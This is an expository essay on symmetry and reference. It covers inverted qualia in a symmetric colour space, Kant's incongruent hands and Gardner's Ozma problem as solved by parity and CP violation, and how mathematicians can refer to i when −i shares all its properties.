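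## What could a thinker notice if its colour space were perfectly symmetric?

Human colour space is asymmetric, but defenders of Locke's thought experiment can imagine a creature whose colour space is exactly symmetric. Suppose every colour it sees consists of three numbers, one for each of three channels (red, green and blue), and nothing distinguishes one channel from another. All six permutations of the channels are then automorphisms. One leaves everything in place, three swap two channels, and two rotate all three. It takes two anchors to exclude every rival, since the third channel follows by elimination.

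The philosopher David Chalmers imagines someone with a physically identical twin whose red and blue experiences are swapped. He uses the case to argue that the physical facts do not logically determine qualia, the felt qualities of experience. In a December 2025 post, *Inverting qualia with group theory*, Taylor asks which mental operations on colours the twins could share without revealing the swap.

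### Equivariant processes

Write x for the image that the creature sees, with three numbers at each point, and g·x for the same image after the permutation g has acted on its channels. A process f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every permutation g and every image x.

In other words, it makes no difference whether we permute the channels before the process or after it.

An inversion is undetectable only if every operation the twins share preserves it. Suppose the original experiences x, the twin experiences g·x, and both carry out f. The original ends up with f(x) and the twin with f(g·x). For the twin to remain an exact inversion of the original, f(g·x) must equal g·f(x). Otherwise, the two may go on to say different things, although they are supposed to behave identically. The equation must hold for every image x and every permutation g by which a twin might differ.

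Turning an image grey by replacing the three numbers at each point with their average is equivariant, because an average doesn't depend on order. The formulas used in television aren't equivariant, because they give green more weight. Capping all the numbers at the same maximum is equivariant too. A less obvious example, from Taylor, is to find the strongest channel in the top-left corner and then swap the other two channels across the whole image. This is equivariant because if we permute the channels first, the strongest channel is still the one left unswapped.

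Naming the dominant colour aloud is not equivariant. A red image yields the word "red". If we swap red and blue in the image before naming, the word is "blue". If we apply the swap after naming, the word is still "red", because permuting colour channels doesn't change a sound.

### The twin that rotates colours the other way

Suppose someone tells both twins to imagine their surroundings with red turned to green, green to blue, and blue to red. The twin whose red and blue are swapped learned the word "red" from blood, which gives it a blue experience, so it starts by turning blue experiences green. The table shows the results for three objects, with the word each twin would use in quotation marks.

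| Object | Original | Twin, following the words | Twin, making the original's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | red becomes green, "green" | blue becomes green, "green" | blue becomes red, "blue" |
| Leaf | green becomes blue, "blue" | green becomes red, "blue" | green becomes blue, "red" |
| Sea | blue becomes red, "red" | red becomes blue, "red" | red becomes green, "green" |

A twin that follows the words gives the same answers as the original but performs the opposite rotation, from red to blue to green and back to red. If it changed its experiences in the same way as the original did, all three of its answers would differ. Taylor concludes that the two cannot both perform the original's rotation, and says the analysis corrected an earlier intuition that they could.

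If the twin's colours differed from the original's by a rotation, both could rotate them again without conflict, because two rotations give the same result in either order. A swap causes a conflict because it reverses the direction of travel around the three channels, just as a reflection reversed "next clockwise" on the compass. The same conflict arises on a perfectly symmetric hue circle. Imagining a swap instead of a rotation also causes a conflict, since two different swaps give different results depending on which comes first. Of the six permutations, only the one that changes nothing is an equivariant process.

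The creature can still imagine rotated colours if it has samples to work from. Suppose it sees or remembers blood, a leaf and the sea, and we count these samples as part of the input. It can then follow the instruction to give whatever matches the blood the colour of the leaf, whatever matches the leaf the colour of the sea, and whatever matches the sea the colour of the blood. This instruction is equivariant because any permutation of the colours changes the samples along with the rest of the scene. The twin carries out this instruction when it follows the words.

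Without samples that distinguish two colour channels, the creature cannot favour one over the other. Suppose its processing f is equivariant and its input fully determines the result. If a permutation g of the channels leaves an image x unchanged, then g·f(x) = f(g·x) = f(x), so g also leaves the result unchanged. The result is therefore at least as symmetric as the input. A creature that saw and remembered only grey could not comply with a request to imagine any colour it liked, because grey is the same in every channel. A creature that saw and remembered only pure red could not go on to imagine green rather than blue, because swapping the green and blue channels leaves red unchanged.

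An image whose three channels differ in strength provides the missing order. Taylor shows that all six rearrangements are then available if the creature defines them by rank, for example "strongest to middle, middle to weakest, weakest to strongest". Depending on the image, this rule rotates the channels from red to green to blue or in the reverse direction.

### What the creature can report

Words and gestures have no colour channels, so permuting the channels does not change them. When the output of f is a word, g·f(x) = f(x), and the condition for equivariance becomes f(g·x) = f(x). The creature must therefore give the same answer to every image in an orbit, so its answer can depend only on which orbit the image is in. If it sees a single colour with the values 9, 4 and 0, it can report that one channel is strong, another is moderate and the third is at zero, but not which channel is which.

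This doesn't stop the thinker from using colour words. If it remembers samples, its input is the colour together with those samples, and the orbit of that whole collection determines which sample the colour matches. "Red" can then mean "the same colour as blood". The twin learns the word in the same way, and the two agree about every object, as Locke's two people agreed about violets and marigolds.

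The creature can also tell that two colours differ by comparing them. A permutation acts on both colours at once and never makes different colours equal, so the comparison has the same result for every pair in an orbit. If someone rewired the creature's eyes overnight but left its memory alone, the sea would no longer match the sea it remembered, and the creature would notice. If the same change also applied to its memories, every comparison would have the same result as before.

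The twins' colours cannot be compared in this way. Taylor argues in the discussion of the post that even joining their brains would not reveal the inversion. The brains are physically identical, so any mechanism that compared them would register a match. A permutation within one creature changes both colours being compared, but the supposed inversion changes only the inverted twin's. If permuting either twin's colours separately leaves an output unchanged, that output cannot depend on whether their colours match.

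### Labels that two people cannot match

Kleiner reached a parallel result about theories of consciousness. Kleiner calls experiences non-collatable if each person can label their own but no procedure can match one person's labels with another's. Suppose two people with the symmetric colour space each label their three pure colours 1, 2 and 3. They can agree about every relation among the labels even if one person's 1 is the other's 3. A statement about the labels therefore means the same to both only if it stays true under every relabelling that preserves the relations (every automorphism). Kleiner calls the labels in one orbit an equivalence class, and only the class has a shared meaning.

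In an abstract in World Wide's *Group Actions*, a listing of research talks, Kleiner writes that only what the automorphisms leave unchanged in a space of qualities has a well-defined referent, and that individual qualities do not. Kleiner says this appears to limit any theory or experiment about individual qualities, but thinks mathematical theories can overcome the limit.

For Kleiner, the limit concerns what people can establish together. For the person having an experience, there is still a fact about which experience in the equivalence class it is. This further fact comes from the assumption that people have access to their own experiences in a way that nobody else does, since the mathematics yields only the classes.

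In later work on Newman's problem, Kleiner changes the definition of structure. The usual definition requires only a suitable set of pairs, which is why the problem arises. Kleiner also requires experience to have a feature that persists through exactly those changes that preserve the relation. The felt similarity of two shades might be such a feature, since it persists if the shades change but remain similar, and disappears if they stop being similar. An arbitrary set of pairs need not have any such feature, so claims about the structure of experience are no longer trivially true. Kleiner concludes that the Newman problem disappears from consciousness science, but leaves open whether the same solution works elsewhere.

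The new definition can determine which relations belong to experience, but not which experience occupies which place in the structure. Every automorphism preserves the relations and therefore the matching features. Swapping red and blue throughout the symmetric creature's experience thus changes nothing that the definition refers to.

The definition also has trouble with rigid structures, as Kleiner acknowledges. Any two relations that make a domain rigid have the same automorphisms, so automorphisms cannot distinguish them. Kleiner answers that a relation cannot figure in a claim about structure if it makes its domain rigid by itself, though several relations can if they do so only jointly. This seems a serious drawback, because it excludes "lighter than", which makes any finite scale of greys rigid but looks like a perfectly good relation among experiences.

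### Equivariance between the world and the brain

*Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (Oizumi, Lim and Kanai, 2026) makes symmetry the basis of a broader theory of experience. It applies equivariance to the step from a stimulus to a brain state. The condition is f(g·x) = ρ(g)·f(x), where x is now the stimulus, f(x) is the resulting brain state, and ρ(g) is the change in the brain state that corresponds to the change g in the stimulus. In the paper's colour example, g rotates the hue, so the brain states for all hues at one lightness and saturation form a circular orbit.

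Oizumi and colleagues assume that the geometry of experience matches that of these brain states. They prove that if two people's brains are equivariant under the same symmetries, the corresponding orbits have the same shape, so both people have a circle of hues. The relations between different orbits depend on learning and can vary from person to person. For instance, two people might disagree about whether the letter W is more like M or V.

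The proof doesn't establish whether the two people's reds match, because rotating either circle by any angle leaves its shape unchanged. Oizumi and colleagues treat exact symmetry as an idealisation that researchers can compare real brains with, and they don't try to settle whether felt qualities are intrinsic or relational. Their theory adds a way to study the structure people share, but it doesn't change the result for a perfectly symmetric creature.

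### One experience or six?

When the creature sees a scene that every permutation except the identity would change, the orbit has six members. On a realist reading, these are six possible experiences, and the creature's behaviour cannot show which one it has. On a deflationary reading, they are six descriptions of a single experience, and once we know the orbit there is nothing more to find out.

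The mathematics is compatible with both deflationism and realism. Let x now stand for the creature's total state, including its memories, and let f map each state to the next. If f is equivariant, f(g·x) equals g·f(x), which lies in the same orbit as f(x), so the orbit of the next state depends only on the orbit of the present one. A deflationist can therefore follow the creature through its whole life using orbits alone and predict everything it says, and a realist who follows one member of each orbit will make the same predictions.

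The deflationist must use orbits of total states, because the orbits of separate images can miss a change that a creature would notice. Swapping the strongest and middle channels of an image keeps it in the same orbit, and so does leaving it unchanged. But a creature that remembers the original image can notice the swap, because the pair of images before and after a swap is in a different orbit from the pair when nothing changes.

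Liu (2024), in *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia*, supports the deflationary reading with an analogy from physics. Newton believed in absolute rest, although his own laws allowed no experiment to distinguish it from steady motion. In general relativity, we can take a solution, smoothly rearrange its spacetime points, carry matter and the gravitational field along with them, and get a second solution that no observation could distinguish from the first. Physicists usually regard the two as descriptions of the same situation. Liu argues that qualia likewise have no existence beyond their roles in a structure.

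Liu grants that this interpretation does not strictly follow from the absence of observable differences, though he finds it hard to accept one without the other. Realists have a reason to treat the cases differently, because they think we are directly aware of how red looks. Nobody claims to be directly aware of absolute rest, so physicists can give it up without losing any evidence.

Taylor doubts that anyone could refer to such a quality. Suppose R is the quality that the original experiences and the twin lacks when they both look at blood. If both could obey the instruction "imagine R" without a sample, they would break the symmetry, so nothing the creature can do picks out R. The word "water" is different, because a chemist can find out what it refers to by examining what is in the rivers. A reader who defended realism replied that people refer to the quality by being directly acquainted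 with it, which requires no procedure that anyone else could follow. Equivariance doesn't settle this dispute, because it limits what the creature can do, and they disagree about whether reference has to depend on that.

During the exchange, Taylor conceded that the analysis weakly supported realism, since it revealed no serious flaw in the idea of an inversion. The reader reported moving slightly towards illusionism, the view that these extra qualities only seem to exist.

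## Can left be told from right by description alone?

A perfectly symmetric colour space has to be imagined, but left and right look like a real example of a symmetric domain. Kant drew attention to them in a 1768 essay, *Concerning the Ultimate Ground of the Differentiation of Directions in Space*. A left hand and a right hand can have all the same lengths and angles, yet rotating one can't make it fill the space of the other. Kant called such pairs incongruent counterparts. Huggett (2024), in *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There*, restates the difficulty as a building task. Given a list of all the distances between the parts of a hand, we could build a left hand or a right hand, and either would match the list.

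The list leaves this open because reflections preserve distances. A brick has no incongruent counterpart, since a reflection through its middle maps it onto itself, but a hand has no such reflection. Huggett's rule is that, in ordinary space, a body differs from its mirror image exactly when it has no plane of symmetry. The rule is not quite right in three dimensions, because a brick skewed in every direction has no such plane, yet its mirror image is the same brick rotated. This exception doesn't affect Kant's argument, because a hand has no symmetry of any kind.

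### The lone hand

Kant wanted to prove that space exists independently of the things in it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Imagine that the first thing ever created is a single human hand.
2. It must be either a left hand or a right hand. Otherwise it would fit equally well on either side of a human body, which is impossible.
3. The relations among its own parts don't make it left or right, because they are the same in both kinds of hand.
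4. Its relations to other bodies don't either, because there are no other bodies.
5. Its handedness must therefore depend on something else, which Kant took to be its relation to space as a whole.

Relationists hold that all spatial facts are facts about relations among bodies, and they reject the second step. On Huggett's version of their view, a hand is left-handed because it fits or matches other things, such as left gloves and other left hands. The question of whether a hand is left or right doesn't arise for a hand alone in the universe.

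Kant's reason for the second step was that a body might appear later. If a perfectly symmetric body does appear, the lone hand will match one of its hands and not the other. Kant counts "it matches this one" and "it matches that one" as two possible outcomes, but they describe the same arrangement. To get two outcomes, he has to assume that the body's hands already differ as left and right, which is the point in dispute.

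If the body wears a ring on one hand, there really are two possible outcomes, and nothing about the lone hand determines which will happen. Huggett thinks this is harmless, because the descriptions of the hand and the body also don't determine how far apart they will be, and nobody posits a hidden property of the hand to settle the distance. *Mirroring as an A Priori Symmetry* (Saunders, 2007) quotes a similar remark by Weyl, that if God had begun with a right hand instead of a left one, the plan of the universe would have changed only when he made the second hand, which could match the first or not.

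Whether a hand and its reflection are incongruent also depends on the space they are in. On a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist, a letter F that slides once around the band comes back as its own mirror image. Three-dimensional spaces can have the same kind of twist, and a right hand that travelled around such a space could return as a left hand. Mathematicians call these spaces non-orientable because nobody can choose a handedness at one point and carry it consistently to every other.

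Baker (2012), in *"The Experience of Left and Right" Meets the Physics of Left and Right*, takes this as evidence that no inner property makes a hand left, since the travelling hand never changes shape. Nerlich (2009), in *Incongruent counterparts and the reality of space*, instead grounds handedness in the orientable structure of space and argues that relationists can't explain what their relations mean without it. Relationists do need to explain what has that structure if only the scattered bodies are real, and Huggett, who defends them, admits that nobody has yet given a fully satisfactory explanation.

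### A message to a distant galaxy

In 1964 the science writer Martin Gardner posed a practical version of the puzzle, which he called the Ozma problem. We are exchanging signals with a civilisation in another galaxy, and neither side knows where the other is. How can we explain what "left" means if we can send only pulses and can't point to anything that both sides observe? The signals are limited to pulses because a radio wave can twist like the thread of a screw, and the listener could use the twist to learn which way is left. Sending a picture dot by dot doesn't help, because the listener would need to know which side to start each line from.

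Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* recounts a version of this problem by the physicist Richard Feynman, in which a Martian asks what we look like. Many things are easy to explain. For example, we can give our height in hydrogen atoms, which are the same size everywhere. But if we say that the heart is on the left, the Martian has no way of knowing which side we mean.

A listener can't learn which side is left from a message about distances and angles, because whatever the message describes has a mirror image that fits the message equally well. Messages about physics have the same problem if the laws are mirror-symmetric. Suppose we describe an experiment without using any words for handedness, and add that its needle swings to the left. The description fits both our apparatus and its mirror image, so the listener may build either. Under these laws, the needle of the mirror-image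 apparatus swings to the right, so a listener who built that one would have followed every instruction and learned the wrong side. If the apparatus is its own mirror image, nothing in the laws makes the needle swing to one side rather than the other.

Magnetism does not let us tell left from right by description alone, even though physics students use a right-hand rule to find the north pole of a coil. As Feynman (1957) explains, the students need a hand rule again to work out which way the magnet pushes a wire. Someone who used the left hand both times would swap the names of the poles but predict the same movements.

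### Cold cobalt

Until 1956 physicists assumed that all the laws of physics were mirror-symmetric, a principle called the conservation of parity. Two particles with the same mass, charge and lifetime cast doubt on this assumption. One decayed into two pions (a lighter kind of particle) and the other into three, and parity conservation did not allow a single particle to do both. Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, reviewed the evidence and found none that either supported or refuted the principle for the weak interactions, which cause many radioactive decays. They proposed new experiments to test it.

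One of their proposals used atomic nuclei that spin and emit electrons as they decay. Forman (1982) explains the reasoning in *Parity*. Suppose the nuclei all spin counterclockwise as seen from above, and most of their electrons fly downward. In a mirror standing beside them, the nuclei spin clockwise, but most of the electrons still fly downward. If the mirror image is then turned upside down, its nuclei spin counterclockwise again, as in the laboratory, but most of its electrons fly upward. If the laws are mirror-symmetric, both must be possible behaviours of the same nuclei, so equal numbers of electrons have to go up and down.

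Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957), in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, carried out the test with cobalt-60:

1. They grew a thin crystal layer containing the cobalt on top of a salt crystal, which they cooled to a very low temperature so that heat would not scramble the spins.
2. They raised a coil around the specimen, and its magnetic field helped line up the spins.
3. Two counters measured gamma rays (high-energy light) in different directions. Aligned nuclei emit them unevenly, so the difference showed how good the alignment was.
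4. A small crystal about two centimetres above the cobalt flashed when electrons hit it, and the team counted the flashes.
5. They repeated the run with the field reversed. A single electron counter could thus compare emission along the spin with emission against it.

"Along the spin" follows the right-hand convention here, so a nucleus turning counterclockwise as seen from above has its spin pointing up. The counter recorded more electrons when the spins pointed away from it. The specimen warmed up in about six minutes, and the difference disappeared as the spins lost their alignment.

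The number of electrons at an angle θ to the spin varies as 1 + α cos θ. After correcting for scattered electrons, Wu and colleagues put α at about −0.4 for electrons moving at six tenths of the speed of light. That gives 1.4 electrons against the spin for every 0.6 along it, even though the nuclei were only about 60 per cent aligned. To check whether a distorted magnetic field caused the effect, the team put cobalt on a plastic disk in the same housing, where it would not get cold enough to align. The large asymmetry did not appear in this sample.

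Feynman used the result to tell a distant listener who has built a model of a human where to put the heart. The listener places the model so that most of the electrons from the cobalt fly from its feet towards its head. The listener then sends a current through a wire in the same magnetic field, with the electrons in the wire moving from the model's face to the back of its head. The field pushes the wire to the model's left, where the heart goes.

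No step uses a word for handedness. Our description of the body lets the listener tell head from feet and face from back. This fixes two directions in space and leaves only one reflection, which the cobalt excludes. If the listener winds the coil the other way, the field and the spins reverse, and most of the electrons fly in the opposite direction. The listener then has to turn the model upside down to follow the instruction, and the wire still moves to the model's left.

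### A listener made of antimatter

The instruction still has one gap. Every kind of particle has an antiparticle, with the opposite charge if it has any. The electron's antiparticle is the positron, which takes the electron's place in antimatter atoms. Wu and colleagues concluded that the weak interactions also change if we exchange particles with antiparticles. But early evidence suggested that the laws stayed the same if we made this exchange and also reflected everything. Physicists call this combined symmetry CP, for charge and parity.

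If CP symmetry were exact, a listener made of antimatter who followed Feynman's instruction would put the heart on the right. The listener would use anti-cobalt and positrons, mistaking them for our cobalt and electrons. Asking for negative charges wouldn't help, since the listener can't tell which charge we call negative. In 1957 Feynman saw no other way to find out whether the listener was made of matter or antimatter.

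In 1964 physicists found that some decays of neutral kaons violate CP symmetry, as Lin (2023), in *CP Violation in K0L Decays*, recounts. The long-lived neutral kaon is a mixture of a particle and its antiparticle, so physicists made of either kind of matter can identify it by its lifetime. It often decays into a pion, a neutrino or antineutrino, and either a positron or an electron. Exact CP symmetry would make the last two equally common. Writing N₊ for the number of decays with a positron and N₋ for the number with an electron, we can measure the imbalance as

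δ = (N₊ − N₋) / (N₊ + N₋).

The KTeV Collaboration analysed 298 million of these decays in *A Measurement of the KL Charge Asymmetry* and found a δ of 0.003322, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.000058 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.000047. At that value, a million decays yield about 501,660 positrons and 498,340 electrons. *New Results on Kaon Decays from NA48* gives a preliminary value of 0.003317 from about 200 million decays at another experiment. The random error in δ is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of decays, so a listener who counted 2.3 million decays would measure a δ about five times as large as its random error.

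We can extend the message by telling the listener to compare the more common of the two light charged particles with the light charged particles in nearby atoms. If the charges are the same, the listener is made of antimatter and should put the heart on the other side.

Physicists still regard one larger symmetry, CPT, as exact. It exchanges particles with antiparticles, reflects space and reverses time. *Measurement of the charge asymmetry for the K_S → πeν decay* (2018) describes a test of CPT that compares δ with the same quantity for short-lived kaons. CPT doesn't reopen the Ozma problem, because two parties who can exchange questions and answers already agree about which events come first.

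### Is handedness more than a relation?

Both parties can therefore use the laws of physics to fix what "left" means. Each can prepare its own cobalt, and the decays match because the laws are the same in both galaxies. The philosopher John Earman argued in 1989 that such laws also refute relationism. If left- and right-handed things behave differently, he reasoned, there must be a real difference between them, and relationists have no way to express it.

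Dasgupta (2020), in *How to Be a Relationalist*, answers with a fictional example from Oliver Pooley. In it, physicists discover that matter consists of tiny hand-shaped particles, called handrons, which are red or green. When two handrons collide, each changes colour if and only if it is left-handed. A relationist can state a law without the word "left": of any two congruent handrons, both change colour on collision or neither does, and of any two incongruent handrons, exactly one does.

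This law leaves more open than the original. In a universe containing only two congruent handrons about to collide, it implies that both will change colour or neither will, but not which. It also makes the result of one collision depend on the results of others that may be thousands of miles away. Pooley, in *Handedness, parity violation, and the reality of space* (2002), accepts that relationists can account for parity violation but counts this non-locality as a drawback. Huggett argued in *Reflections on Parity Nonconservation* (2000), which predates the paper on Kant, that parity-violating laws require spacetime to have an orientation, a consistent standard of handedness throughout it.

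Dasgupta replies that observation supports only the relational law. If every handron were flipped, everything would look the same, so no observation can show that the colour-changing handrons are aligned with an orientation rather than against it. One could still argue that some orientation must exist because it would explain why distant collisions agree, but Dasgupta answers that a theory that left the alignment open would be as indeterministic and non-local as the relational law.

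Dasgupta also explains how "left" could be useful without naming an inner property. People could introduce two marks and agree only that hands with the same mark are congruent and hands with different marks are not. They could give the first hand either mark, but that choice would determine the mark on every other hand. Dasgupta thinks our words "left" and "right" work this way.

Saunders goes further and denies that parity-violating physics comes in two versions. Physicists can write the equations in left-handed or right-handed coordinates, and on his view both describe the same world. He imagines an apparatus that rings a bell when a foot fits its shoe. The mirror-image apparatus also rings for the mirror-image foot, so reflecting everything at once is undetectable. The laws do exclude reflecting some things relative to others. For example, the weak interaction gives certain molecules slightly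 different energies from their mirror images, so the laws relate their handedness to that of other weak processes. In response to the charge of non-locality, Saunders suggests that the fields of the weak interaction can serve as a local standard of handedness, because they exist everywhere.

Baker gives a relational description of cobalt decay and credits the approach to Carl Hoefer, Huggett and Pooley. Decays that emit electrons and decays that emit positrons have opposite handedness, and "right" is our word for one of the two kinds.

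The relationists seem to have the stronger argument about evidence, since every measurement of handedness compares one handed thing with another. Whether their laws are satisfactory depends on whether Saunders's fields remove the non-locality and, if they don't, on how much one minds it. The solution to the Ozma problem doesn't depend on this dispute, because Feynman's instruction requires only that cobalt decays in the two galaxies match, which both sides accept.

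### Telling left from right without cobalt

People could tell left from right long before 1957. Huggett asks what a brain needs in order to do this, assuming that its relevant processes are mirror-symmetric and deterministic. Suppose a person's body and brain are also perfectly symmetric. We shine a light on the left hand, and the person correctly thinks "it's left". If we start again and shine the light on the right hand, everything that happens is the mirror image of what happened before. The person therefore has the same thought, which is now false. The creature with symmetric colours had the same limitation, since it had to give the same answer for every image in an orbit.

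A lasting asymmetry removes the limitation. Huggett's example is a brain with an L-shaped part on one side and an R-shaped part on the other. Baker points out that the asymmetry can be outside the brain. He imagines a creature with a symmetric brain but lopsided eyes, which give the brain a positive charge when the creature sees the sign "MIT" and a negative charge when it sees the mirror-image sign "TIM". The creature can reliably distinguish the signs even though its brain stays symmetric.

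Such asymmetries let a person use the words correctly, but they don't help a distant listener with a different body. Whether a message can tell that listener which side is left depends on which relations it may mention. Distances and angles leave both assignments of "left" and "right" possible, and so do gravity and electromagnetism, because reflection preserves their laws too. Adding cobalt decay leaves only one assignment if the listener is made of ordinary matter, and adding kaon decay removes the need for that assumption. Nobody could have worked this out from the meaning of "left" or from geometry, and a physicist who checked all the laws known in 1955 would have concluded that the Ozma problem had no solution.

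## How do mathematicians refer to i when −i has all the same properties?

Feynman could tell a distant listener which side is left because one law of physics breaks the symmetry between left and right. The two square roots of −1 also mirror each other, but no experiment can tell them apart. No real number has a negative square, so mathematicians added a new number i such that i² = −1. But (−i)² is also −1. *Galois Theory* (2024) describes someone inventing the complex numbers who intends to add one square root of −1 and ends up with two.

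### A reflection that preserves all the algebra

Every complex number has the form a + bi, where a and b are real. Conjugation replaces a + bi with a − bi, and so swaps i with −i. It is an automorphism, as we can check with two numbers a + bi and c + di:

1. Applying conjugation twice gives back the original number, so it is one-to-one and leaves no number out.
2. The two numbers add up to (a + c) + (b + d)i. The conjugate of this sum is (a + c) − (b + d)i, which is also the sum of a − bi and c − di.
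3. Their product is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. The conjugate of this product is (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i, which is also the product of a − bi and c − di.
4. A real number has b = 0, so conjugation leaves it in place.

Any formula built from addition, multiplication and names of real numbers is therefore true of i if and only if it is true of −i. For example, both solve x³ − 2x² + x − 2 = 0. *Galois Theory* calls two complex numbers indistinguishable from the standpoint of the reals if they satisfy the same polynomial equations with real coefficients, and proves that each number is indistinguishable only from its conjugate. Allowing infinitely long polynomials (convergent power series) makes no difference, so i and −i both satisfy e^(πx) = −1.

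The two square roots of 2 are easier to tell apart. The formula "x is the square of a real number" is true of √2 and false of −√2, because real squares are never negative. It doesn't distinguish i from −i, because it is false of both. Replacing "real" with "complex" doesn't help, since every complex number is the square of a complex number.

Conjugation is the only nontrivial automorphism of the complex numbers that fixes every real number. If an automorphism g fixes the reals, then g(i)² = g(i²) = g(−1) = −1, so g(i) is either i or −i. Since g(a + bi) = a + b·g(i), g is the identity in the first case and conjugation in the second. The base size is therefore one, as it was for the five towns on the road, and a single anchor at i would be enough.

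This count assumes that the structure includes the real numbers. The bare field, which is the complex numbers with only addition and multiplication, has many more automorphisms, and some of them swap √2 with −√2. *Complex numbers* (2026) defines a conjugation in this setting as an automorphism that returns every number to itself when applied twice and whose fixed numbers form a copy of the reals. The bare field contains many such copies.

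Describing i as the square root of −1 with a positive imaginary part is circular, because the imaginary part of a + bi is b, the coefficient of i. In the usual diagram, i lies above the real axis and multiplying by i turns the plane a quarter turn anticlockwise, but only because people chose to draw i above the axis. As with the compass, something outside the algebra has to fix the direction of turning.

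### No causes, and one construction too many

With towns or places, we may always have overlooked a causal link. Numbers make a cleaner test because, on the usual view, they are abstract. They have no location and cause nothing, so nobody can point to i or detect it with an instrument. Being identical to i is a property that only i has, but Breckenridge and Magidor argue in *Arbitrary Reference* that it couldn't have helped anyone to name i, because we can't single out that property until we can already refer to i.

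In the 1830s the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton defined complex numbers as pairs of real numbers, with the multiplication rule

(a, b)(c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc).

The pair (0, 1) then has the square (−1, 0), which represents −1, so we can define i as (0, 1). The sign of the second entry distinguishes i from −i, which is (0, −1). But that sign is a fact about pairs, and conjugation, which takes (a, b) to (a, −b), doesn't preserve it. Hamilton could have defined i as (0, −1), and every theorem would have read the same.

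Leonhard Euler used the symbol i in the eighteenth century, before mathematicians defined complex numbers as ordered pairs of real numbers. Some mathematicians instead build the complex numbers from two-by-two matrices, in which one root of −1 is a quarter turn anticlockwise and the other a quarter turn clockwise. One isomorphism matches the pair (0, 1) with the anticlockwise turn, and another matches it with the clockwise turn. Both preserve addition, multiplication and the real numbers, so defining i in one construction does not settle which root it names in the others.

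### If numbers are only positions, why are there two?

Mathematical structuralists hold that a number is only a position in a structure. In *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, Shapiro defends a version in which these positions are objects that exist whether or not anything occupies them. John Burgess raised a problem for this view in 1999, and Jukka Keränen developed it in 2001. Ketland (2006), in *Structuralism and the identity of indiscernibles*, calls it the Burgess–Keränen objection.

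If numbers have only structural properties, then i and −i share all their properties. If things that share all their properties are the same thing, then i = −i. Adding i to both sides gives 2i = 0, so i = 0, which is false because i² = −1 and 0² = 0.

*Chasing Individuation* (2016) quotes a simpler example from Keränen. Among the integers under addition alone, 1 and −1 have the same structural properties, because changing every sign preserves sums. Changing every sign also preserves sums of residues, which some neural networks learn to add. Multiplication distinguishes 1 from −1, since 1 × 1 = 1 but (−1) × (−1) is not −1, but it doesn't distinguish i from −i, because conjugation preserves products as well as sums. *Chasing Individuation* adds that the problem arises for every structure that isn't rigid.

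The problem is worse if a position is the structural property that a complete structural description expresses. *What i and -i could not be* points out that i and −i have the same complete description, so one property would have to be both numbers.

James Ladyman replied in 2005 that two things can be distinct even if neither has a property that the other lacks. They only need to stand in some relation that neither bears to itself, which makes them weakly discernible. For instance, i is the additive inverse of −i, because the two add up to 0, but not of itself, because i + i is 2i. In *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, Button reports two similar cases. A complex number that isn't real is the conjugate of another number but not of itself, and any two points in space are some distance apart, while no point is at a distance from itself.

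Weak discernibility establishes that there are two roots, but not which is which. The additive inverse relation holds in both directions, so swapping the roots leaves it unchanged. Similarly, on the compass, the orbit of a pair showed that two cells stood for different points, but not which points. The formula for the additive inverse relation, "x + y = 0", also contains an equals sign, so it is doubtful whether the relation can explain what identity and difference consist in.

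Some structures contain objects that are not even weakly discernible. The simplest example in Leitgeb and Ladyman's *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology* is a graph with two points and no lines, where the points are not related by anything except being different. Leitgeb and Ladyman conclude that nothing beyond the structure itself has to account for the identity or difference of its places. Shapiro likewise argues that mathematical practice presupposes identity and doesn't require a further fact that makes each object the one it is.

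The better answer to why x² = −1 has two solutions seems to be that the theory of complex numbers implies it. A structuralist can accept that as readily as any other theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain how a symbol could come to name one of the two solutions.

### What does the symbol name?

Gottlob Frege thought that numbers are objects. He wrote in 1884 that points in space are indistinguishable when considered singly, whereas each number has its own peculiarities. He also held that anyone who uses a symbol for an object needs a criterion for deciding whether any given thing is that object. Robert Brandom argued in 1996 that complex numbers are a counterexample. Conjugation shows that i and −i have no peculiarities that distinguish them from each other, so by Frege's standard nobody could have introduced "i" as the name of an object.

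A follower of Frege can reply that complex numbers are Hamilton's ordered pairs of real numbers, in which i is (0, 1) and −i is (0, −1), so the two can be told apart. But then it is a fact about i that its second entry is positive, and outside that construction no one has any reason to believe this. The main objection to Brandom's challenge is that Frege's standard may be too strict, since mathematicians calculated correctly with i for decades before Hamilton offered a definition that came close to meeting it.

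In *An “i” for an i*, Shapiro (2012) proposes that "i" works like a parameter, and gives up the assumption that it picks out one particular square root of −1. A parameter is a symbol that a reasoner introduces in the middle of a proof, as in "let p be a prime number greater than 100". The reasoner may then use only what is true of every such prime. Leng, in *An ‘i’ for an i, a truth for a truth*, explains the idea with an example that Shapiro adapts from the linguist Craige Roberts. Someone recalls a chess set that came with an extra pawn and says that they never needed the extra pawn. The remark makes sense even though, if the box held nine white pawns, none of them was the extra one. We could even name the extra pawn and keep talking about it.

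Calculations with i fit this description. From i² = −1 we can derive (1 + i)² = 1 + 2i + i² = 2i. The derivation uses only the fact that i is a square root of −1, so it works for either root.

Leng finds this plausible but thinks Shapiro loses an advantage by it. His structuralism was supposed to take mathematical statements at face value, treating number words as names of objects. Its fictionalist rivals, who see no reason to believe that mathematical objects exist, read an unstated preface into arithmetic, roughly "suppose that these symbols satisfy the axioms". Critics complain that mathematicians say no such thing. But Shapiro now needs an unstated preface too, "let i be a square root of −1". His preface removes the assumption that the symbol stands for exactly one object, whereas the fictionalists' removes the assumption that the objects exist. Leng asks why "2" couldn't also be used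 without naming a particular object, if "i" can.

The account also has to explain how a sentence containing "i" can be true, since a sentence with a parameter normally has no truth value until the parameter has a value. We could count the sentence as true if it holds for both roots and false if it holds for neither. Every sentence of pure complex analysis then gets the correct truth value because, by conjugation, it holds for one root if and only if it holds for the other. But the sentence "i is the pair (0, 1)" is neither true nor false when the two candidates are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which may be what a structuralist wants. Another proposal is that "i" partially denotes each root.

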